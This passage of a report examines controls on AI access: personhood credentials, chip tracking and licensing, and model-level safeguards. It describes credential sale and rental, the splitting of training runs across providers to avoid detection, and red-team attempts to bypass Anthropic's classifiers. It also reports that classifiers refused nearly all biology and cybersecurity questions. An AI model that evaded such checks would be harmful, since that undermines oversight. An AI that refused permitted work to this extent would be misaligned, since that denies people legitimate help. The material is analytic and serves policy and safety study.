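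Suppose Maya has enrolled and uses two services, an AI company called Alpha and a compute provider called Beta. Real tags are much longer than the ones in the table.

| Maya's action | Tag her phone sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an account at Alpha | 7f3a | Alpha has not seen the tag and accepts her |
| Opens an account at Beta | c219 | Beta has not seen the tag and accepts her |
| Applies to Alpha again with a new email address | 7f3a | Alpha finds the tag on file and refuses |
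| Returns to Alpha after a ban | 7f3a | Alpha finds the tag on its blocklist and refuses |

Alpha can keep Maya out without learning her name. But her tags at Alpha and Beta, 7f3a and c219, do not match, so Beta cannot find out that Alpha has banned her even if the two companies compare records. If they used one shared service name in the formula, Maya would have the same tag at both. They could then enforce a joint ban, but they could also combine everything they know about her.

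Her privacy also depends on how the phone makes the secret key. If the phone picks it at random, the issuer cannot compute her tags. If an app derived the key from her passport number, a government with a list of all passport numbers could compute every citizen's tag at Alpha and find which one is 7f3a.

A service can allow each person more than one account by adding a counter to the formula. Maya could then open, say, three accounts at Alpha that Alpha cannot link, which would let her keep her work separate from her private life. If Alpha banned one of them, she would still have the other two.

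### How an issuer can tell that someone is new

The cryptography only preserves a limit that the issuer has already enforced. The issuer can check for duplicates using government documents, biometrics, vouching or simultaneous gatherings.

An issuer that relies on a document can record that an ID number has been used without recording which credential it gave in return. It can then refuse a second application with the same number without being able to trace the first credential. The document could be a passport chip or one of the mobile licences or European wallets discussed earlier. People with more than one document could still get more than one credential. Someone with two nationalities, for example, may hold two passports. Adler and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document.

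Biometrics reach more people, since nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint. The largest such project outside government is World, which Altman co-founded and which was called Worldcoin until October 2024. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain on which World built its system, explains how it enrols people in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023). The applicant visits an Orb, a spherical camera, and shows it a QR code containing the public key from their phone. The Orb checks that a live human is present and computes an iris code from the pattern of their irises. If no iris code already on file resembles it, the system adds the applicant's key to its list. Buterin thinks an in-person scan with special hardware is much harder to fool than a video from the applicant's own phone.

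Many people download World's app but never visit an Orb, so its count of IDs overstates how many people it has verified. In April 2025, World counted 26.1 million IDs but only 12.35 million people verified by an Orb, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. The number of verified people had passed 10 million that January, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million verified humans amid continued legal blocks*. By late September it was 16.9 million, and World aimed to reach 100 million within a year, according to Eightco (2025), a company that invests in World's token. Growth then slowed sharply. By July 2026, just over 18 million of the 39 million people who had joined were verified, or about one person in 450 worldwide, according to Eightco (2026).

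### Why biometric registers get harder to run as they grow

A uniqueness check compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, whereas a face match compares one applicant with one document, so small error rates add up in a uniqueness check. If f is the chance that the scans of two different people match by accident, and N is the number of people enrolled, the chance that a newcomer matches nobody is (1 − f)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−Nf). The chance that the issuer wrongly refuses a newcomer is therefore about 1 − e^(−Nf).

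| People enrolled (N) | Wrongly refused if f = 10⁻¹⁰ | Wrongly refused if f = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 1 billion | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | 55% | 0.8% |

These rates are illustrative, but they show why a system that works well at World's present size might fail at its intended size. If all 8 billion people applied in turn at f = 10⁻¹⁰ and nobody reviewed the refusals, the issuer would turn away about 2.1 billion. Ordinary face matching would fail at a far smaller size. At NIST's limit for comparing a selfie with a document, one false match in 10,000, an issuer with only 10,000 people on its register would refuse 63% of newcomers.

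The issuer can lower f by demanding a closer match before it refuses anyone, but it will then miss more people who come back for a second credential. It can also have staff review each refusal, as NIST requires when a provider searches its records for a face. That review is harder if the issuer has deliberately kept little except iris codes, because staff may have no photograph or name to help them decide whether the newcomer and the earlier applicant are the same person.

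### Vouching and gatherings

In a web of trust, existing members vouch for newcomers. Applicants to Proof of Humanity must upload a video of themselves, pay a deposit and find a member to vouch for them. Anyone can then challenge the video and receive a reward if they persuade an online court that it is false. BrightID holds video calls in which participants verify one another.

Both methods use ordinary cameras, and Buterin warned in July 2023 that such checks might work for only another one or two years. The World Economic Forum had found live face-swapping tools on sale by April 2025, which suggests he was about right. Vouching is also better at showing that a person exists than that they have enrolled only once. Someone who moves in several social circles can collect a credential from each, and Buterin expects the rich and well-connected to collect the most. People who know no members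 cannot join.

A gathering is a simpler way to establish uniqueness, since nobody can be in two places at once. The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed "pseudonym parties", events held at the same time in different places, where each attendee receives one credential without showing a document or submitting to a scan. Encointer, a project for local digital currencies, applies the idea to small groups that meet in person. Idena moved it online, where members all solve puzzles during the same short session and write puzzles for one another.

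The online version is less secure than it once was, because AI can now solve many of the puzzles that used to stop it, and one person could have software take part under a hundred names. Physical gatherings avoid this problem, but everyone must appear at a fixed time, and again whenever credentials expire, which may explain why nobody has run them on anything like World's scale. A dishonest local group could also falsely report that people attended.

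Buterin recommends combining methods. A web of trust that starts with a few hundred friends of the founders will miss most of the world, but one that starts with tens of millions of people who have passed an iris scan might work. He thinks vouching could then do more of the checking as its algorithms improve.

### Sale and rental

In 2023, neither World nor Proof of Humanity seemed to be facing many deepfake attacks. Buterin's explanation was that it was cheaper for attackers to pay poor people to enrol. When a recruit holds the buyer's QR code up to the Orb, the buyer's key goes on the list, and the buyer controls a credential backed by genuine irises. Buterin guessed that many people would do this for $30, and thought such sales had already begun.

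A credential bought this way should work nearly every time, so each success costs about $30. By the earlier calculation, a $15 forgery costs $750 per success against a document check that stops 98% of attempts. Proof of personhood could therefore be the easier check to beat for an attacker who needs one account. It does better against an attacker who needs many, because a buyer has to find another person for each credential, while a forger who finds a method that works can reuse it at little cost.

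Adler and colleagues add that a strict limit makes credentials expensive, because the seller gives up the only one the issuer will provide. But the price depends on how much people need the credential. Someone who has never heard of a service that requires it loses nothing by selling.

Buterin's remedy is to let people enrol again and cancel their earlier credential, so a buyer would be paying for something the seller could cancel the next day. This works only if people know they can re-enrol and can get to an Orb. It doesn't prevent rental, because an owner who lends a credential for an hour to open one account has no reason to cancel it. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do this on a large scale wherever a service lets one credential open unlimited accounts.

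World has since tried to tie each credential to its owner's face. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next* (Torpey, 2026) describes the version that World sells to companies for Zoom calls. Software compares a new selfie and frames from the call with the photograph that the Orb took, a signed copy of which stays on the user's phone. A successful check lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. A buyer would have trouble using a stranger's credential. But the check depends on a remote selfie, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section, and a seller could agree to take a new selfie whenever the buyer needs one.

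### Lost credentials and lasting bans

People lose phones, and a thief or hacker can steal the key. If an issuer has kept no record of who holds which credential, it can't tell which one to cancel when someone asks for a replacement. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, short expiry dates, or storing some encrypted identifying information.

A replacement credential has a new secret key, which produces new tags. If Maya reports her phone lost and enrols again, her phone will no longer send the tag 7f3a to Alpha, and Alpha will treat her as a new user. Buterin's right to re-enrol makes credentials harder to sell, but it would also let every banned user return.

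The issuer could limit replacements, but that would hurt people who keep losing their phones. It could instead keep a record that lets a new credential inherit the old tags. That would recreate the link between a person and their activity that the design was meant to avoid, unless the issuer kept the record in a system that no single party could read. Buterin describes such a system for other purposes but concedes that it would be complex, and in the simpler designs a ban ends when the person replaces their key.

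### The power of issuers

An issuer whose credential many services require can shut people out of all of them, and it can issue credentials for people who don't exist. Buterin points out that outsiders cannot fully verify how an Orb was built, so a hidden flaw might let World or a dishonest manufacturer produce unlimited identities. World's team proposed regular audits of the Orbs. Buterin also recommends that each credential be able to prove which manufacturer's device issued it, so that services can reject credentials from a manufacturer whose devices are compromised. Governments could misuse the system too, by banning the Orb so that dissidents cannot enrol, or by making citizens enrol with keys that officials control.

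World's link to OpenAI adds a conflict of interest. If OpenAI required its users to hold a World ID, Altman would have a stake in both the company that requires the credential and the one that supplies it.

*Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* (2023), a post on a cryptography blog, describes widespread concern that the project might one day misuse the biometric data from its eye scans. Buterin is less worried, because the system he examined kept iris codes rather than full scans. Anyone who scanned a person's eyes could find out whether that person had enrolled, but not what they had done with the credential.

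Regulators have mostly objected to how World obtained the data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had gathered there, because World had induced people to consent by giving them its WLD tokens. The Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 and likewise found that the tokens had made consent invalid. Torpey also lists action by authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia.

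None of these findings concerns the zero-knowledge proofs, and a project that used passports or gatherings might avoid them. But the Kenyan and Philippine decisions do affect efforts to limit the black market in credentials. Buterin saw regular token payments as a good way to teach people what their credential is worth and to bring them back to cancel one they had sold. The court and the commission held those payments against World.

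Buterin also objects that, even with an honest issuer and perfect cryptography, people lose the ability to keep several separate identities online if most services allow only one account per person. In 2023 he suggested letting people buy extra accounts at a rising price, with N accounts costing N² dollars. Ten would cost $100, which an activist could perhaps afford, while ten thousand would cost $100 million. In a 2025 essay on digital identity, he also warned that a government or employer could force people to reveal their secret key, exposing everything they had done under it, and he argued for many overlapping forms of identity, none of them dominant.

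### What proof of personhood can control in access to AI

An AI company would find the credential most useful for enforcing quotas and bans. Suppose a rival developer wants ten million answers from a model within 30 days for distillation, and the company allows each person 1,000 requests a day. One account yields 30,000 answers, so the rival needs 334 accounts. If signing up takes only an email address, one employee can open them all. If it takes a personhood credential, the rival needs credentials from 334 people, which would cost about $10,000 at Buterin's price. A well-funded developer could easily afford that, but it would have to recruit hundreds of strangers, any of whom might reveal the scheme, and replace them as the company banned them.

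Quotas and bans do little to prevent harm that takes a single session. Someone who wants a model's help with one attack needs only one account, and a personhood credential would let them in as easily as anyone else. Like a passport, the credential also doesn't show who uses the account afterwards.

Several controls described earlier require facts that a personhood credential deliberately leaves out. The credential would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order depended on users' nationality. It cannot show OpenAI that an applicant for Daybreak works in computer security, let alone what they intend to do. With the credential alone, a compute provider could not find out who owns a corporate customer. Investigators could not trace misuse to a person either, so the most a user risks is losing access.

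Adler and colleagues note that holders could combine the credential with proof of other facts, such as where they live. A user with an electronic passport could in principle prove their citizenship without giving a name. That would come much closer to what the June order required, but it would again depend on government documents. Each extra fact also narrows the group an anonymous user might belong to, since few people are at once Canadian, over 60 and experts in cryptography.

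Proof of personhood therefore makes most sense for AI companies at the lower levels of tiered access. A developer could offer its ordinary models to anyone who proves personhood, and ask for names only from people who want fewer safeguards. It would still need another route for people without a credential, which is nearly everyone, since only 18 million people hold one. It would also have to specify which level of World ID verification it required. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), each company that uses World ID chooses that level, and EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) confirms that full proof still requires a visit to an Orb.

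The leading AI developers still rely on government ID when they check individuals. Among the companies that have adopted World's tools, those closest to AI mostly serve AI agents and their developers. In April 2026, World named Exa, a search engine built for AI; Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents; the hosting company Vercel; and the login company Okta, according to a release from Eightco that month.

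### Credentials for AI agents

These companies are interested because an AI agent can now shop, book and browse by itself, and a website cannot easily tell a customer's assistant from a fraudster's thousand bots. Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people should be able to lend their credential to an agent. The agent would disclose that it was a machine but could prove that it acted for a real person. If it caused harm and its owner did nothing, the website could suspend the owner and every other agent using the same credential.

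World began offering something similar in March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that AgentKit lets verified people cryptographically delegate their World ID to agents, and that it works with Coinbase and Cloudflare's payment system for agents. A World spokesperson quoted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, said that a website can apply a single limit to all the agents one person runs. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI* describes how World later opened AgentKit to more users.

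A limit per person may be enough for a ticket seller or a restaurant, but it is less adequate for an agent that can break into computers. A delegated credential shows that someone authorised the agent, but not that they are watching it. Axios reports that Okta and Vercel are working with World on a way to confirm that a human approved a particular action, which would be better evidence of supervision.

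A victim may also want compensation, and Adler and colleagues accept that nobody can sue an agent's owner without knowing who the owner is. *AgentID Protocol* (2026), a draft technical standard, takes the opposite approach to World's and would require every agent's identity to be traceable to a verified person or organisation. Those people and organisations would have to be verified first, and that check would face the same forged documents and faces as any other.

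## The case for controlling chips and workloads instead of customers

A forged passport does not change how many chips a customer uses, where those chips are, or how much electricity they draw. Supporters of hardware controls therefore want governments to regulate chips and the workloads run on them, whoever owns or rents the chips. The idea suits frontier training best, because a frontier training run needs too many chips to hide easily.

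### Smuggled chips

Governments have so far controlled physical chips mainly by checking who buys them. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). He had never before acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

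Huang described the supply chain as very complicated. Nvidia sells chips to companies that build them into computers, and many of those computers then change hands several times. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. Under US law, Nvidia is responsible for what a reseller does with the chips only if Nvidia knows that the reseller means to divert them, though it is not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out.

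Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained his company had complied with export controls. If he is right, a seller can check its own buyers properly and still lose track of its chips, because they are diverted after a later sale. His testimony doesn't establish how many chips smugglers have moved.

Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald summarise a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme in which non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, stood in for servers already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. These deceptions didn't require generative AI, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a data centre could use AI-generated footage to fool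 a remote video inspection. They rate checks on export paperwork as low in effectiveness, partly because people can forge the documents.

### Recognising a training run

Workload classification is identifying what kind of job a customer is running without reading its code or data. Heim and colleagues sort the available signals by how deeply the provider has to inspect the job.

| Signal | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
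|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours used | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Data on the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Data on each machine | How busy its chips and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data | Normally not | The provider cannot normally inspect it |

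A provider would start with the billing records, which rule out nearly everyone because few customers rent tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network. Among those who do, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep the chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. A model that serves the public instead sends out answers all day, and its load rises and falls with demand.

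In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on different kinds of heavy computing, in some cases from power use alone. But most of these researchers ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, so classifying jobs in commercial data centres would probably be harder.

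Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If 1,000 customers run large jobs and 10 of them are training frontier models, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of those 10 and about 50 of the other 990. Roughly five in six flags would be false. Heim and colleagues would therefore also ask customers to declare what they are running, and have staff investigate unclear cases.

Heim and colleagues expect that customers with a strong motive will disguise their work. A developer could add pauses or pointless traffic to a training run, but it would be paying for chips that were doing nothing useful. It could also train for a month with one provider, save the partly trained model, and continue with the next. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations uses 32,000 H100s for 30 days at each of three providers. Each provider counts only about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, well below a threshold of 10²⁶.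 Heim and colleagues suggest also measuring the rate of computation, which at each provider would be high enough to finish the full run in 90 days. This does not help if the developer splits the run across several providers at the same time, though that is technically harder.

Changes in training methods may blur the pattern even if no one tries to hide it. Heim and colleagues treated reinforcement learning as a smaller step after the main training run. In this step, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Developers now devote much more computation to it, and generating the attempts uses chips in much the same way as answering customers. A classifier built on the 2024 pattern could mistake part of a training run for ordinary use.

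Monitoring workloads requires no new chips. The provider installs the monitoring software, and six providers interviewed by Heim and colleagues said that providers often already collect such usage data to improve their services. The data show how much a customer computes and when, but not what the customer is working on. The software cannot detect anything in a data centre whose owner does not cooperate, and smuggled chips are likely to end up in such data centres.

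### Timing a signal to a chip

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that nobody could establish where a chip was, or who owned it, after export. One way to check a chip's location is to have a server at a known location send it a random number to sign with its secret key, as in the clone test for passports, and time the response. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how a regulator could use the speed of light to convert the delay into a distance, then combine the results from several servers.

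Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel to the chip and back, so a chip that responds in t milliseconds can be at most 150 × t km away. The table applies this to a server in Singapore and a chip that its owner claims to keep there. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore.

| Response time | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
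|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | No |
| 5 ms | 750 km | No |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | Yes |

A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17.3 milliseconds to respond. The owner can delay a response but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never nearer. A response in less than 17.3 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, but a slower one doesn't show that the chip is there, because the network may just be busy. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance the response time allows.

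All this works only if the secret key stays inside the chip. If a smuggler extracted the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could respond in the chip's place while the chip ran in Shenzhen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection for the key. It also describes a more private version, in which the chip contacts the server, measures the delay itself, and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

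Timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one in Shenzhen, but perhaps not from one just across the Malaysian border.

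*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates timed signals as highly feasible but estimates that they would take two to four years to be ready. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective and not invasive, and include them among measures that could be ready in about a year. No regulator uses timed signals for export controls yet, and they offer little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

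### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department set rules for tracking the location of advanced AI chips after export or monitoring inventories of them, as Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the methods in the draft as data centre inspections, company statements and timed signals. Commerce's choice of method would matter a great deal, since a company's statement is much easier to falsify than a signal's response time.

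The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

On the day of Huang's testimony, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, according to Faisal. The act was not yet law in early December, but it has a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

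Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that reports where its chips are. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, which is only about three times as many as a single 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a date for the requirement or explain what would happen to a company that refused.

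The owner of the chips installs a program on its servers, and the program sends Nvidia readings such as power use, temperature and how busy each chip is. Nvidia has published the source code and says the program cannot change anything on the server. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, each chip also signs a record of its configuration, which Nvidia compares with the values it expects. The signature is evidence that the chip is genuine and unaltered, but smuggled chips are genuine too, so the signature can't identify them. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, does not support this signed check.

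A smuggler can also leave the program uninstalled. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the service began as optional for owners. A chip that stops reporting is a warning sign only if someone knows it should be reporting.

### Licences and meters inside the chip

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing but doesn't disable it. On-chip licensing would make the chip slow down or stop when its licence ran out. The manufacturer would build a counter into a secure part of the chip, and a regulator would issue digitally signed licences, each valid for one chip and a set number of operations. The chip would check the signature and count down as it worked. Researchers call the method offline licensing because the owner could load the next licence from a file, without connecting the chip to the internet.

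A licence for 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 29 days at the rate used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A smuggled chip would be useless within a month unless its new owner could obtain another licence or break the lock. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use up 100,000 of these licences, so a regulator would almost certainly notice someone preparing for one.

Al Ramiah and colleagues include offline licensing in a proposed "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt training above a certain size. They also include a fixed cap on the number of operations and a "fixed set" design that restricts which chips can work together. The owner of 10,000 chips could then use them in small groups for ordinary work but not join them together for frontier training.

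These designs are much less mature than location checks. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of their mechanisms are not ready to use, particularly those that require hardware changes. One problem is that an owner might install an older version of the chip's built-in software that lacks the restriction. Scher and Thiergart think the H100's protection against this is probably too weak, so reliable controls may need new chips. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches or hardware tracking. If that is right, no licence scheme could disable the chips it has already sold.

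Only the chip's designer can install such a control, and buyers have reason to distrust the control. A regulator that can withhold licences can shut down a foreign hospital's computers as easily as a smuggler's, and a thief who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences. The scheme is fairly private, however, because the regulator learns how much computation an owner has requested for each chip but not what the owner does with it.

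### Registries of chips and clusters

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of which chips exist and who holds them, with a chain of custody that follows each chip from the factory to the data centre. The manufacturer would enter the serial number, and every later seller would have to record the transfer. An inspector visiting a data centre would then know which chips should be there.

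US records fall short of this. According to Avellar and Grunewald, export filings show the total that companies have shipped, but not what is in a building today. One exception is a group of approved foreign data centres that must keep inventories and report twice a year.

An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a share d of the registered chips is missing, a random sample of n chips will include at least one missing chip with probability of about 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. If 5% are missing, a sample of 60 gives about a 95% chance of detecting it. If 1% are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. The replicas in the Super Micro case would fool an inspector who only read the labels, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works. On newer chips, an inspector could also request a signed response, which an empty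 case cannot produce.

A registry of large clusters would be simpler to run than one of individual chips, because there are far fewer clusters and they are hard to conceal. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a cluster of 32,000 chips draws about 45 megawatts. A government could compare the registry with domestic electricity connections to find unregistered clusters. It could do much less about one in a country whose government wanted to hide it.

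Registries need little new technology, but they depend on many participants being honest. Small resellers are likely to be the weakest participants, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has too few staff to monitor them all. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the bureau accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do. Registries also reveal more about customers than the other hardware controls do, and a full list of who owns which chips would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies.

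### Whether hardware controls can do without identity

A hardware control needs to identify the user only if the rule it enforces treats users differently. If governments banned every training run above a certain size, a provcould stop any larger run without knowing who the customer was. Enforcing a ban on keeping a certain chip in China would also require only the chip's location. But most current and proposed rules let some people do things that others may not, and neither a meter that measures computing use nor a timed signal that locates a chip can show which group a user belongs to.

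Remote access is the clearest example. In his opening statement, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass every location check, so detecting the breach requires knowing who is renting them. This is why the November 2026 export rule makes data centres investigate who owns their customers.

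The researchers who propose hardware controls mostly accept this. In Heim and colleagues' procedure for classifying workloads, the provider first confirms that it has verified the customer's identity. Al Ramiah and colleagues include know-your-customer (KYC) checks in their pause button, even though a pause would apply to everyone. Avellar and Grunewald recommend more thorough checks on buyers, including automated searches of company filings for hidden links to banned firms. They also recommend auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer. Licences and registries both name an owner, which could be a shell company with a hired director.

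Hardware controls still reduce how much depends on a customer's claimed identity. A shell company that lies about its owners still cannot train a frontier model on chips that stop working after a month, or make a chip in Shenzhen answer a server in Singapore within five milliseconds. Identity checks are still needed for chip owners and very large renters, but these are few enough for a provider or regulator to investigate in person.

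Chip and workload controls don't stop someone from misusing AI through an ordinary account. A request for help with a cyberattack uses about as much power and network traffic as a request for help with a tax return, and the chip that processes it may be registered, licensed and in its approved location. Distinguishing the two requires a safeguard that examines the content of requests.

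## The case for safeguards that apply to every user of a model

A safeguard that examines requests can treat a verified customer and a stranger with a forged passport the same way. Its supporters want developers to make models safe enough for the stranger to use, so that a false identity gains him little. In the earlier calculation of when a forgery pays, better identity checks lower p, the pass rate, while safeguards on the model lower V, the account's value to the attacker. If a forgery costs $15 and an account is worth $10,000 to the attacker, forgery pays once more than 0.15% of attempts pass. If the model refuses most of what the attacker wants, so that the account is worth only $100 to him, that threshold rises to 15%.

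### Removing dangerous material before training

A model trained without material on a subject should be worse at that subject, whoever is using it. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to try leaving material out, because once they publish the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, they cannot monitor users or take the model back.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

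| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of its 57-point improvement over K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and differ mainly in later training, when Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Much of the new hacking skill probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removal may work better where the danger comes from particular facts, as in some parts of biology.

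An attacker also loses little if one developer removes material and another does not. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's model was already better at these tasks than the released Kimi. Defenders who download Kimi also get the weaker version, even if they can prove who they are.

### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can also use classifiers. Anthropic trains some classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. A rule might permit help with chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons.

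*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first version of these classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the same version cut the success rate of attempts to get past the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

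*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that needs less computation. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, screens every exchange as the model writes. It sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The probe can be oversensitive because it does not block anything by itself. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

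Testers then made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system over about 1,700 hours. Nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. The testers found one serious weakness, or about 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older system. The difference may partly be luck. At the older rate, they would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the new system is cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it is harder to defeat.

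Even a flag rate of 0.05% produces mostly false alarms if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier flags 50,000, so even if it catches all 100, only one flag in 500 is correct. Blocking 50,000 requests inconveniences few people, but banning 50,000 users or reporting them to the police would be indefensible, so a developer needs more evidence before it does either.

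These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which ordinary users seldom ask about. Classifiers for cybersecurity and biology in general block far more legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 handed over about 8% of its tasks to a weaker model, mostly science questions. It also reports that Vals AI, another tester, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

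Over 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, in which a weaker model takes over, according to WinBuzzer (2026). A fallback is gentler than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. But users need to know when it happens. Anthropic at first planned one restriction that users could not see, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that they could mistake an altered answer for an ordinary failure of the model, and Anthropic made the restriction visible.

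Anthropic later rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model in the company's tests. The change mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

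More capable models may need stricter classifiers. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's improved classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still blocked more than the classifiers on Opus 5, a less capable model.

No developer expects classifiers to stop everything. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to bypasses, and has proposed judging each bypass by four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is close to V, since a bypass that gives an attacker nothing new is worth little. A developer can also correct a classifier for all users at once, whereas a better identity check won't catch forgers who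 already have accounts unless the provider checks everyone again.

### Patterns across accounts

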